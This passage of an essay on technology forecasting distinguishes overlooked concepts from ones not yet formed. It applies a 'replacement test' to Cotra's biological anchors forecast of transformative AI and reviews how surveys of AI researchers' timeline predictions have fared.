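A forecaster can still often describe what a concept will do before anyone has formed it. Gordon mentions people at the beginning of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a set. Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, describes invention as linking a need with an effect that can satisfy it, and says the process may begin with a need that existing methods don't satisfy. In such cases the forecaster can state the need before anyone has found the effect. He could not have done this for X-rays, because the effect was discovered first.

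Cryptography shows how much he could have stated. With the methods known in 1968, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair needed its own key. The thousand or so people who used the leading shared computers would have needed about 500,000 keys to write to one another privately, and a million people would have needed about 500 billion.

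Anyone who expected a network of millions could therefore have asked whether someone would find a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. They could not have named the answer, public-key cryptography, and might well have guessed that a central office would hand out the keys, in line with the usual assumption at the time that every system would have an operator. But asking the question and estimating the probability would still have improved on the forecasts that left it out.

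Physics can also show what is possible before anyone knows how to do it. In 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington argued from measurements of atomic masses that stars could get their energy by turning hydrogen into helium. He wrote of people one day controlling such energy, for their well-being or their suicide. He knew roughly how much energy was there, but not that fission, discovered in 1938, would be the first reaction people used to release it on a large scale. He also could not predict from physics when people would control this energy, and a century later no commercial power station runs on hydrogen fusion.

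Finally, a forecaster can estimate how often new concepts arrive. MacIntyre himself accepts that scholars can explain why some periods produce more discoveries than others. Suppose a field has produced three decisive and unforeseen concepts in thirty years, and such concepts arrive independently at a steady rate. The expected number in the next ten years is one. The chance of none is e^(−1), or 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. The steady rate is an assumption, and a trend of the kind that Popper distrusted. The estimate also depends on who judged the three concepts to be decisive.

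Some evidence suggests that the rate at which new concepts arrive depends on more than the luck of individual genius. In 1922 Ogburn, who later led the 1937 study of new inventions, and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Packet switching and public-key cryptography were later invented independently by more than one person too.

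### When the missing ideas first appeared in print

In the July 1945 *Atlantic Monthly*, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war, described an imaginary desk called the memex. It would store its owner's books and papers on microfilm. The owner could link any two items, build a trail of linked documents and give a friend a copy. Ted Nelson introduced the word "hypertext" for linked writing in a 1965 conference paper. Forecasters could have used Bush's idea without reading his article. Licklider admits in the preface to *Libraries of the Future* (1965) that he had often heard of the memex but read the article only after a colleague noticed it was missing from his references.

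Murray Leinster's story "A Logic Named Joe" appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1946. In the story, every home has a "logic", a set with a screen and keyboard that makes video calls, shows the news and answers questions from a distant store of information. A faulty logic starts telling people whatever they ask, including how to commit crimes. By 1967 the home terminal was a fairly ordinary prediction, and both Bell and the team of Kahn and Wiener made it.

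Packet switching is the omission from Gordon and Helmer's study that is hardest to explain. It divides a message into short blocks that travel separately through a network with no centre. Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, described it in a 1962 paper and more fully in a series of reports dated August 1964. Many of Gordon and Helmer's respondents also worked for RAND, which published the study the following month. Yet no such network appears on the automation panel's final list. Four years later, Licklider and Taylor built their plan on packet switching.

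Public-key cryptography, by contrast, did not exist when any of these forecasters wrote. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, worked out in 1970 that it was possible, but the agency kept his work secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976. Between 1970 and 1976 the idea had been formed but not published, so it had not been overlooked.

The other early dates in the table come from an engineer's prediction, a technical paper and two works of fiction. John Mauchly, who helped design the early electronic computer ENIAC, said in 1962 that an ordinary child could master a personal computer. In 1974, Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn set out rules for joining separately run networks. Heinlein gave a character a portable telephone in his novel *Space Cadet* (1948), and Gregory Benford described a hostile program that spread by itself in "The Scarred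 Man" (1970).

| Concept | Early statement in print | Position in the forecasts of 1964–1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked documents | Bush 1945, Nelson 1965 | Overlooked by Gordon and Helmer, and by Kahn and Wiener |
| Home information terminal | Leinster 1946 | Overlooked by Gordon and Helmer |
| Pocket telephone | Heinlein 1948 | Overlooked by Gordon and Helmer, and by Licklider and Taylor |
| Personal computer | Mauchly 1962 | Considered and dropped by Gordon and Helmer |
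| Packet switching | Baran 1962 and 1964 | Overlooked by Gordon and Helmer |
| Malicious software | Benford 1970 | Unformed |
| Network joining independent networks | Cerf and Kahn 1974 | Unformed, though Licklider and Taylor described the result |
| Public-key cryptography | Diffie and Hellman 1976 | Unformed |

### How many gaps were overlooked

These dates make it possible to classify the gaps in coverage. Of the eight developments used above to measure it, Gordon and Helmer missed seven entirely. Kahn and Wiener missed three of the seven due by 2000, and Licklider and Taylor missed three of the eight. That makes 13 gaps:

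- Five were overlooked. They concern the personal computer, the pocket telephone and linked documents.
- Seven were unformed. They concern public-key cryptography, malicious software and the joining of independent networks.
- One, the absence of social media from Gordon and Helmer's forecast, could go either way. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people living alone know thousands of others through a machine and lecture to audiences over it, but no company profits from holding their attention.

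The split depends on how strictly one defines each concept. Bush's memex was a private desk, so a strict scorer could say he never described linked documents open to anyone. The two gaps for linked documents would then count as unformed, leaving three overlooked. A generous scorer who accepts Forster would count six as overlooked. The overlooked share is therefore between a quarter and a half, but the sample is small and leans towards famous omissions. Six of the unformed gaps come from two concepts, public-key cryptography and malicious software, which were missing from all three forecasts. Counting each concept once gives three overlooked, three unformed and one unclear.

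Further research could move a concept from unformed to overlooked but not the other way, because the overlooked concepts are already known to have been published. For example, someone may yet find a description of malicious software from 1960, which would make it an overlooked concept.

### Why the remedies differ

Forecasters can overlook fewer concepts by searching engineers' reports, research proposals and fiction as well as other forecasters' work. They also have to keep what they find, or they will lose good ideas, as Gordon and Helmer lost the personal computer.

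Forecasters cannot find a concept that nobody has formed yet. They can state needs that nobody yet knows how to meet and reserve some probability for outcomes not on their list, though how much to reserve is a separate problem. A reserved probability is less useful to a planner than a named possibility. A telephone company told in 1964 that there was a 30 per cent chance of an unlisted outcome would have known to stay flexible, but if it had been shown Baran's reports, it could have tested his design.

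Forecasters can also apply the wrong remedy. Attributing every past omission to the limits of human foresight gives them an excuse to stop reading, while blaming every omission on poor reading will lead them to trust their lists too much once they have read enough.

### Picking the right prophet afterwards

Leinster's story is easy to find now because he turned out to be right. Science fiction magazines printed thousands of stories in the 1940s, and nobody reading them in 1964 could have known which one described the future home. MacIntyre makes a related point with a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg. A moderately good player can win it for the Confederates, although General Lee lost. The player knows from the start which units will fight and where, while Lee did not know there would be a Battle of Gettysburg. Anyone who traces the web back to Bush has the same advantage as the player.

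This is a good reason not to give Leinster much credit for foresight, and it shows the drawback of a wider search. Arb scored Heinlein's difficult predictions at one right out of 17, which gives a very rough idea of the odds. If speculative ideas in general came true at that rate, a forecaster who collected them should have given each about a 6 per cent chance.

He could still have used such a list without knowing which idea was right, just as an insurer doesn't need to know which house will burn down. It would have been a mistake to present all 17 ideas as predictions, or to leave them out because each was unlikely.

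The objection is also weaker for some ideas than for others. Leinster gave no reason to expect his logics, but Baran supplied a design and calculations showing that his network would survive the loss of many of its parts. By 1965 Nelson and the engineer Douglas Engelbart were separately working on systems of linked documents, and ARPA was paying for Engelbart's research. A reader at the time could have seen that these ideas deserved more than 6 per cent. Gordon and Helmer could have learned about Baran's idea simply by asking a colleague.

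## How to tell which error spoiled a forecast: the biological anchors report

Most failed forecasts contain both wrong quantities and missing concepts, so finding an example of each doesn't show which one spoiled the conclusion. The *replacement test* can help: we replace the wrong value with the true one, leave everything else unchanged, and work out the conclusion again. If the new conclusion is correct, the wrong number was enough to explain the failure; otherwise, at least part of the error came from something else, perhaps a missing concept. Bickerton's argument against Moon rockets, for example, is still wrong with a better fuel, because he left out the ratio of fuel to payload.

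The test requires a forecast whose author set out the reasoning as separate inputs, and few long-range forecasts qualify. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy does. It forecasts when to expect *transformative AI*, meaning roughly AI that would make the economy grow ten times as fast, and her median date was 2050. A guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, says the draft report has probably had a major influence on AI safety researchers. But in February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

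Transformative AI had not arrived by October 2026, so nobody knows the right date. For now, the test can only show whether a corrected forecast agrees with what people expect today, which could also be wrong. Alexander puts the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s.

### From biology to a date

Cotra compared the computation needed to train a transformative model with the computation an AI project could afford each year. She measured both in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. The forecast date is the year when a project can first afford the required computation.

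Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used biology to make six estimates, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | What Cotra took from biology | Median FLOP to train |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Computation the brain does per second | 10^31 |
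| Genome | Information in the human genome | 3 × 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Computation the brain does per second | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | Computation the brain does per second | 10^38 |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumed that a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP a second. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, which gives 10^24 FLOP. She multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because AI models learn much less efficiently than children. For example, GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading. For the evolution anchor, she estimated that animals' nervous systems had together performed 10^25 FLOP a second for 10^16 seconds. She based that estimate on nematodes, tiny worms that each do very little computation but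 are extremely numerous.

The neural network anchors carried the most weight. They start from a model that uses 10^16 FLOP for each second of its experience, ten times Cotra's estimate for the brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. She then applied a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per second of experience, and P is the number of parameters. The model must learn from K × P^α examples, each H seconds long. Researchers estimate K and α from existing models.

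Cotra considered a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She gave it 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per second, and assumed that each example lasts an hour, or 3,600 seconds. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion examples, and training takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the 2020 price of roughly 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that would have cost about $200 million.

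She then lowered the probability of amounts of computation that companies could already afford. AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program, had used about 10^23 FLOP. She reasoned that if that much or a little more were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it. She therefore removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10 per cent of the short-horizon anchor's. She also gave a 10 per cent chance that all six anchors were too low. The combined estimate spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*.

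The amount of computation companies can afford depends on three trends: computer chips get cheaper, companies spend more on training, and researchers find methods that need less computation for the same result (*algorithmic progress*). At 2020 prices, the short-horizon requirement of 10^31 FLOP would have cost $100 trillion, more than the world produces in a year, so the forecast depended on all three trends continuing.

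Forecasters call the product of the three *effective compute*. Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's model in 2023, defines it in his report for Open Philanthropy as physical computation multiplied by software quality. One FLOP with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the forecast date depends on the growth rate and the compute requirement. Suppose the required compute is ten orders of magnitude above the affordable amount. If effective compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of about 2.5), the gap closes in 25 years. At 0.8 orders a year (a factor of about 6.3), it closes in 12.5 years. If the requirement is a hundred times higher, the gap widens by two orders of magnitude, which adds five years at the slower rate and two and a half at the faster one.

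### Effective horizon length

Training works by making small changes to a model and keeping those that help. In Cotra's formula, H stands for *effective horizon length*, which is how much experience the model must go through, on average, before anyone can tell whether a change helped. That takes almost no time when the task is predicting the next word of a text, but it could take years when the task is running a company.

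Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Her short range had a median of 32 seconds, her medium range about nine hours and her long range a year. A horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times as much training computation.

She reasoned that the horizon could be long because a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution had shaped that ability over generations that lasted months or years. But a model might also learn mostly from short tasks and carry the skills over to longer ones. In one of her calculations, if 20 per cent of the training goes to the shortest tasks, 20 per cent of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on, the effective horizon is 4.4 years. If the share is 80 per cent, it is 15 minutes. This difference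 in the share, which nobody has measured, changes the required computation by a factor of more than 150,000.

Cotra's effective horizon length describes how slowly feedback arrives during training. It is easy to confuse with the *time horizon* published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which describes what a finished model can do. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. A game of Dota, another video game, takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota program learned to play it well with an effective horizon of about two minutes.

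AI Futures Project's *Beyond the Last Horizon* names Cotra's report as the earliest discussion of horizons its authors know of, and uses her definition to explain why AI models stop improving on long tasks when given more time. But a model might complete tasks of many hours after training on problems that gave feedback within seconds, and Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis concerns only how much compute that training would take. Alexander therefore goes too far when he argues that METR's results rule out the shortest of Cotra's horizons on the grounds that existing models already complete most tasks that take people seconds.

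*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by an Epoch researcher, tentatively concludes that effective horizon length can't be used in practice to estimate the computation needed for transformative AI. Horizon length is hard to measure accurately, and developers can save computation by training on easier problems first.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, attacked the report in December 2021. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) contains an imaginary dialogue between himself and Open Philanthropy about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most people in this dispute treat as much the same thing as transformative AI.

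He mainly argued that Cotra's model was missing a concept. If AGI arrived in 2040, he wrote, its makers would get there "via some route that you don't know how to take". The model's inputs might not even describe that route, since the first successful design might have a significant part that wasn't a neural network. He also doubted that scaling up the methods of 2020 would work at all, and guessed that they would stop improving soon after GPT-3's level. AI models have since gone well beyond that level, but their developers changed the training methods as well as the scale, so his guess remains partly untested.

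He was also suspicious of the date. An old joke called Platt's law holds that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the forecast itself, and Cotra's median estimate in 2020 was 2050. He suggested that the inputs were uncertain enough to allow a comfortable answer.

Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the model estimates when one expensive method of building transformative AI would become affordable, so it doesn't need to predict which method will be used. He argued that somebody will probably have built transformative AI by then, using that method or a cheaper one, which makes the estimate a soft upper limit on the date. He had already made this case on Cold Takes in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard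 but still found the model useful.

Cotra had a good answer to the charge that she ignored new methods. She had written that her model would probably overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because data and testing might cause delays, and underestimate it in the long term, because researchers would probably have found a different path by then. If the expensive method works, a new concept can only make the date earlier. Yudkowsky doubted that it works, and if it doesn't, the model sets no upper limit on the date. Karnofsky thought something close to it probably would work, and they had no way to settle this in 2021.

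The reply works less well as a defence of the date. Cotra considered treating her results as an upper limit but settled on "a rough central estimate". If transformative AI arrives in 2032, an upper limit of 2050 is correct, but a central estimate of 2050 is eighteen years too late.

Karnofsky replied to Platt's law partly by disputing the evidence. He did not think past forecasts fitted the law closely, and he noted that people who used the report reached different dates. His own median was forty years away, while others put it at fifteen or less. He also defended Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had earlier made a forecast by comparing computers with the brain. Karnofsky gives Moravec's 1988 prediction as 2010 to 2020, and calls it impressive for its time if transformative AI arrives by around 2060. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives the prediction as 2010, and says Moravec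 moved it to 2040 in 1999. Such a large shift in eleven years suggests that the method left Moravec plenty of freedom.

### Alexander's diagnosis

Alexander began his retrospective with the same question as the replacement test: if the premises were so good, what went wrong in the middle? He took his answer from John Crox, who had compared the growth rates in Cotra's and Davidson's models with figures from Epoch in 2025.

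Both models had effective compute growing 3.6 times a year, while Epoch's figures gave 10.7 times. The forecasters were close on spending and on the price of computation, but did not account for companies training their AI systems for longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress. They assumed that researchers would get about 1.3 times as much from each FLOP every year, while Epoch's figure was three times.

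Cotra had warned that her estimate of algorithmic progress was the weakest of her inputs, and wrote that she had done "very little research" into it. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation later image-recognition programs needed to match AlexNet, a leading program of 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not yet work on it directly, as they can on a narrow, well-defined test, and because it might require progress on several separate problems.

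Cotra's adjustment caused less of the error than the study she started from. Halving every 16 months is the same as improving about 1.7 times a year. Lowering that rate to 1.3 accounts for less than a third of the difference between Cotra's rate and Epoch's, measured in orders of magnitude. Alexander explains that AlexNet's performance had become easy to match by then, and that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found.

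Some readers had noticed the weak input before events exposed it. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster than she assumed. He also pointed out that the model used single values instead of ranges for some of its most important inputs, which made its results too certain. According to Alexander, it gave a chance of less than 10 per cent to dates as early as today's median. Cotra herself wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that most of her effort had gone into the structure and that many inputs "aren't pinned down well".

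### The rebuttal to Alexander

One critic of the retrospective replied that Yudkowsky had been right about the method as well as the date. Rough estimates work well when the forecaster understands each input. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the answer is typically wrong by a factor of four to five. But if one input has no connection to the outcome, estimating the others carefully doesn't help. The critic saw the evolution anchor as a sign of this problem, because most of its computation happens in worms whose nervous systems have little to do with how humans evolved.

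Alexander's defence is that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one would hardly change the date. He may be right about the arithmetic, but the critic's complaint was that if Cotra could include a meaningless estimate at one end, her judgement about the estimates in the middle deserves less trust too. One could fairly answer that Cotra gave the evolution anchor much less weight than the neural network anchors, and used it mainly to cover the possibility that training would take an extreme amount of computation.

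The critic also argued that Cotra's forecast was missing a concept, *test-time compute*. In 2024 developers began to improve their models by letting them do more computation when answering a question, for instance by writing out a long chain of reasoning. By the critic's estimate, GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while earlier versions had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, much of the recent progress came from something Cotra's model did not count.

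Alexander accepts that test-time compute produced a visible bend in METR's time horizons, which Cotra wasn't measuring. He thinks it was too small to matter over a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. Another participant put the gain at about two years of progress and expected it to run out, because a model that computes long enough on each answer costs more than a person. Two years would explain only a small part of the difference between 2050 and the early 2030s.

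### Would Cotra have changed something else?

The replacement test holds the other inputs fixed, but a commenter on the retrospective doubted that Cotra would have done so. He suspected that social pressure had more or less fixed the conclusion in advance, and that if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted other inputs until the date looked respectable again. He was accusing her of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of dishonesty.

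The commenter's evidence was that in 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, in the same direction as opinion around her. She attributed the change largely to further thought and conversation, not to events. Alexander answered that she had little freedom in estimating algorithmic progress, because only one usable study existed. The commenter replied that her 2022 update listed about five changes that brought the date forward, and none was a simple increase in algorithmic progress. So the model had other inputs that a reasonable person could have set differently.

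This shows that Cotra could have reached an earlier date in 2020, but not that she avoided one. The commenter conceded that his suspicion is worryingly hard to disprove. The replacement test can't help, because it corrects the calculation but doesn't show how the forecaster would have reacted to a surprising result. A forecaster can guard against this by publishing the inputs before calculating the date.

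### Running the test

Alexander's figures allow a rough version of the test, assuming that the gap in 2020 was twelve orders of magnitude and that each growth rate stays constant. Dividing the forecasters' total of 3.6 by their 1.3 for algorithmic progress leaves 2.8 for physical computation. Epoch's figures are 3.0 for algorithmic progress and, by coincidence, 3.6 for physical computation.

| Input replaced | Algorithmic progress per year | Physical computation per year | Effective compute per year | Gap closes |
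|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 times | 2.8 times | 3.6 times | 2042 |
| Physical computation | 1.3 times | 3.6 times | 4.7 times | 2038 |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.0 times | 2.8 times | 8.3 times | 2033 |
| Both | 3.0 times | 3.6 times | 10.7 times | 2032 |

The first date is eight years earlier than Cotra's median. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in thirty years requires only 0.4 orders of magnitude of growth a year, a factor of 2.5, so growth in her full model must slow down later. The table is therefore a guide to the relative importance of the inputs, not a new forecast. It supports Alexander's claim that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations.

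Other replacements work nearly as well, however. If the growth rates stay as Cotra had them but the short-horizon anchor is right, the gap from 10^23 to 10^31 FLOP is eight orders of magnitude and closes in 2034. Someone who knew only that 2050 was too late could blame the growth rate or the compute requirement equally well. The growth rate explanation has better support because Epoch has measured the growth rate, while nobody can measure the requirement until transformative AI exists.

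Alexander also cites Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model, which moved the date to 2030. This is weaker support than it appears, because Crox changed more than the growth rates. *Takeoff speeds update* attributes the new date partly to faster growth in computation and algorithmic efficiency. It also says that AI systems could already automate perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the tasks in AI research, which suggested that AGI would need less computation than Davidson had assumed. With at least two inputs changed, the recalculation doesn't show the effect of either alone. The 2030 date also refers to full automation of the economy, which may not coincide with Cotra's transformative AI.

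### How well anyone knows the true value

The test assumes that the replacement value is correct, but estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Cotra also consulted a 2013 study of six fields by Katja Grace, from which Cotra's adviser Paul Christiano derived halving times of 13 to 36 months, equivalent to improvement by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9 a year. Hadshar (2023) reported in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that participants in a forecasting tournament also differed substantially from Cotra on algorithmic efficiency, hardware costs and spending.

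Epoch's figure could also be biased. Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by comparing the performance of models from different years with the amount of computation used to train them. This works if, within any one year, the quality of developers' methods is unrelated to how much computation they use. If developers with the best methods also use the most computation, researchers will attribute some of the benefit of those methods to computation and underestimate algorithmic progress. They will overestimate it if the developers with the best methods use little computation.

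A short research note from August 2025 on this selection bias included a simulation in which the estimate was wrong by up to a factor of four in either direction. The note also applied some experimental results to Epoch's estimate and found weak, speculative evidence that Epoch's estimate was nine times too high.

Suppose these factors apply to the growth rate in orders of magnitude. Epoch's figure of 3.0 times a year is 0.48 orders of magnitude. If that is four times too high, the true rate is 0.12 orders, or 1.3 times a year. This is almost exactly what Cotra assumed, so replacing her value would change almost nothing. If Epoch's figure is nine times too high, the true rate is about 1.1 times a year, and the correction would make her date two or three years later. If it is four times too low, the gap in the table would have closed by 2025.

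So the result of the test depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is still uncertain. If progress was as slow as Cotra thought, the rapid improvement of AI since 2020 needs another explanation. Within her model, the most natural one is that AI needs less effective compute to reach a given ability than she expected. She would still have made a quantity error, but in the compute requirement rather than the growth rate.

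### When a missing concept looks like a wrong number

Algorithmic progress consists largely of new ideas about how to design and train AI models. Cotra's formula combines all of them into one growth rate, so an idea she lacked would appear in her forecast as a rate set too low, as electronics would have in the imagined forecast of 1871. Even with a precise figure for algorithmic progress, it would therefore be hard to tell a missing concept from a wrong quantity.

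In *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 Astral Codex Ten review of the report, Alexander treated this as a strength because any better method counts as algorithmic progress, which the model already includes. It is a strength in one respect, because the model allows for ideas Cotra couldn't name. Popper and MacIntyre showed at most that nobody can describe a future idea in advance, and Cotra didn't try to. She estimated how much progress all such ideas would bring each year, which a forecaster can reasonably do, though her estimate was probably too low.

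It works only when the value of a new idea can be expressed as a saving in computation, and commenters on Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether that is always possible. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether any amount of computation would let a chatbot like ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu replied that more computation improves each method within a certain range but helps little beyond it. He thought new methods mainly let performance keep rising with computation after the old ones have stopped improving.

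Christiano compared Fritz, the chess program that won the world computer championship in 1995, with a modern program. Modern methods would have made it possible to win that championship with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware running the old methods would have made it possible to win for less than a thousandth of the cost. By this measure, hardware mattered much more than ideas. But the old methods basically can't match the best programs of 2015 however much computation they get, so the value of the same ideas has no meaningful upper limit when measured against the performance of 2015.

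Hernandez and Brown's study resembles the 1995 comparison. They measured how much less compute later programs needed to match AlexNet's performance, which researchers had already reached in 2012. Cotra needed to know how much new ideas would help researchers reach a level nobody had reached. This mismatch probably explains part of the difference between her rate and Epoch's, and it means that a more careful measurement of the same kind would not have fixed her forecast.

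Davidson avoids part of the problem by limiting his model to improvements in the current approach to machine learning, which excludes the discovery of entirely new approaches. If AGI arrives by a new approach, replacing his rate of algorithmic progress with a higher one might still give the right date, but for the wrong reason. A successful replacement test shows that a different number would have been enough to correct the forecast. To find out why the number was wrong, someone has to list the ideas that produced the faster progress and look for each one in the report, as with the forecasts of the 1960s.

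Test-time compute shows how such a check might go. In 2020 Cotra described something close to it as one reason why the effective horizon might be short. She wrote that developers could train a model to carry out short steps of reasoning, then combine many of those steps to reach a complex decision. Her description rates at least "function only" on the earlier scale, so the concept wasn't missing from her report. But her formula counts only the computation used in training. Raising algorithmic progress from 1.3 to 3.0 would have brought the date close to what people now expect, but anyone who relied on the formula still wouldn't have learned from it that a finished model could do better by computing for longer.

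## How forecasts of AI have fared on both counts

Nobody can score Cotra's date until transformative AI arrives. Other forecasters predicted when AI would reach smaller steps, such as passing a test or writing an essay, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Most of the recent ones gave dates that were too late. These errors don't show whether the forecasters also lacked concepts, because someone can forecast a test score without any idea what kind of system will achieve it.

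### What AI researchers expected, and when it happened

In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of those she contacted, 352 replied, a response rate of 21 per cent. She asked about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, and the researchers estimated the year by which AI would have a 50 per cent chance of achieving each one.

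In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the median answers with what had happened by 2023. By his count, the researchers had placed six milestones too early and six too late. They had correctly dated the first passable high school history essay to 2023. Only one result fell outside their 90 per cent range. They had been nearly sure that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

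Of the six milestones that came sooner than expected, five involve language or code: transcribing accented speech, writing simple Python programs, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no definite answer, and explaining a computer's moves in a game. The overdue milestones include folding laundry, beating the best StarCraft players and beating novices at half of all Atari games. The researchers expected too little of AI in language and code and too much in games and housework, and the two errors roughly balanced to produce the even split.

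Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, sending almost identical questions to recent authors at the same two conferences (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). About 740 people answered, and this time their forecasts did badly. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90 per cent range.

AI had already reached several of the nine milestones. A program called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to reach that level in 2027. They may have assumed that the survey listed only things AI could not yet do, but that would not explain their forecasts for five more milestones. They put these between four and ten years away, and ChatGPT met them when it came out three months after the survey closed.

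Alexander suspects that the researchers were choosing a length of time that sounded reasonable more than they were estimating a date, as in Platt's law. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical milestone date in the second was three years later than in the first. That is halfway between keeping the same date and always answering "in about six years". For something that arrived in 2023, the same answer of "six years" looks prescient if given in 2016 and foolish if given in 2022.

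Another sign of this is that 15 of the 32 medians in the 2016 answers are exactly 2026, ten years after the survey. Grace had also asked for the chance of success by 2026, which may have prompted people to give that year. Either way, the good score of 2016 is weak evidence of skill. Eleven more milestones have come due since Alexander graded the list, including assembling any Lego set and outrunning the best humans over five kilometres, so the score would need to be recalculated.

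The researchers' largest errors concern mathematics. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and in 2022 they expected this in 2037. In December 2024 Grace's group asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026 and hundreds of other open problems by October, although formal validation of the Millennium solution could take several years. If even a small part of this work holds up, the date given in 2016 was about forty years too late.

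### Two wordings of nearly the same question

Grace also asked researchers for two dates for human-level AI. The first was the arrival of *high-level machine intelligence*, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, requested after a list of particular occupations, was when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. In every survey, the researchers put the second date decades after the first. It should be no later, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

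| Survey | Answers | Every task | Every occupation | Second wait ÷ first wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 2.7 |
| Summer 2022 | About 740 | 2059 | 2164 | 3.8 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 4.1 |

The figures for 2024 come from a survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the people who ran the survey cannot fully explain the gap between the two milestones. That gap narrowed from 77 years in 2016 to 56 in 2024. But the natural measure for waiting times is their ratio, which has grown. Researchers in 2016 expected to wait 2.7 times as long for the second milestone as for the first, and in 2024 about four times as long.

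The median changes by a factor of four when the question is worded differently, so it does not reflect a firm belief. Many of these researchers build vision systems or robot arms, and Alexander suggests that they may never have thought about human-level AI in those terms before Grace asked. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the answers to both questions and always showing how widely individuals disagree. Combining the answers would greatly change the headline result, since most news reports quote only the earlier date, but it would also average two answers that cannot both be right.

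The first date has moved earlier in each of the three repeats, by 2, 12 and 5 years. The 12-year move came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. When forecasters revise a well-judged estimate, they should be as likely to move it later as earlier, so three moves in one direction may mean that they keep underreacting to news. This is weak evidence, though, because three moves would all go the same way one time in four by chance.

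The sample could make the forecast dates too early or too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can do. Only 10 per cent of the people sent the 2024 survey responded, and everyone invited had published at one or more of six leading venues. Its authors think it probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less, and those researchers have seen the newest systems first.

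### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and panel

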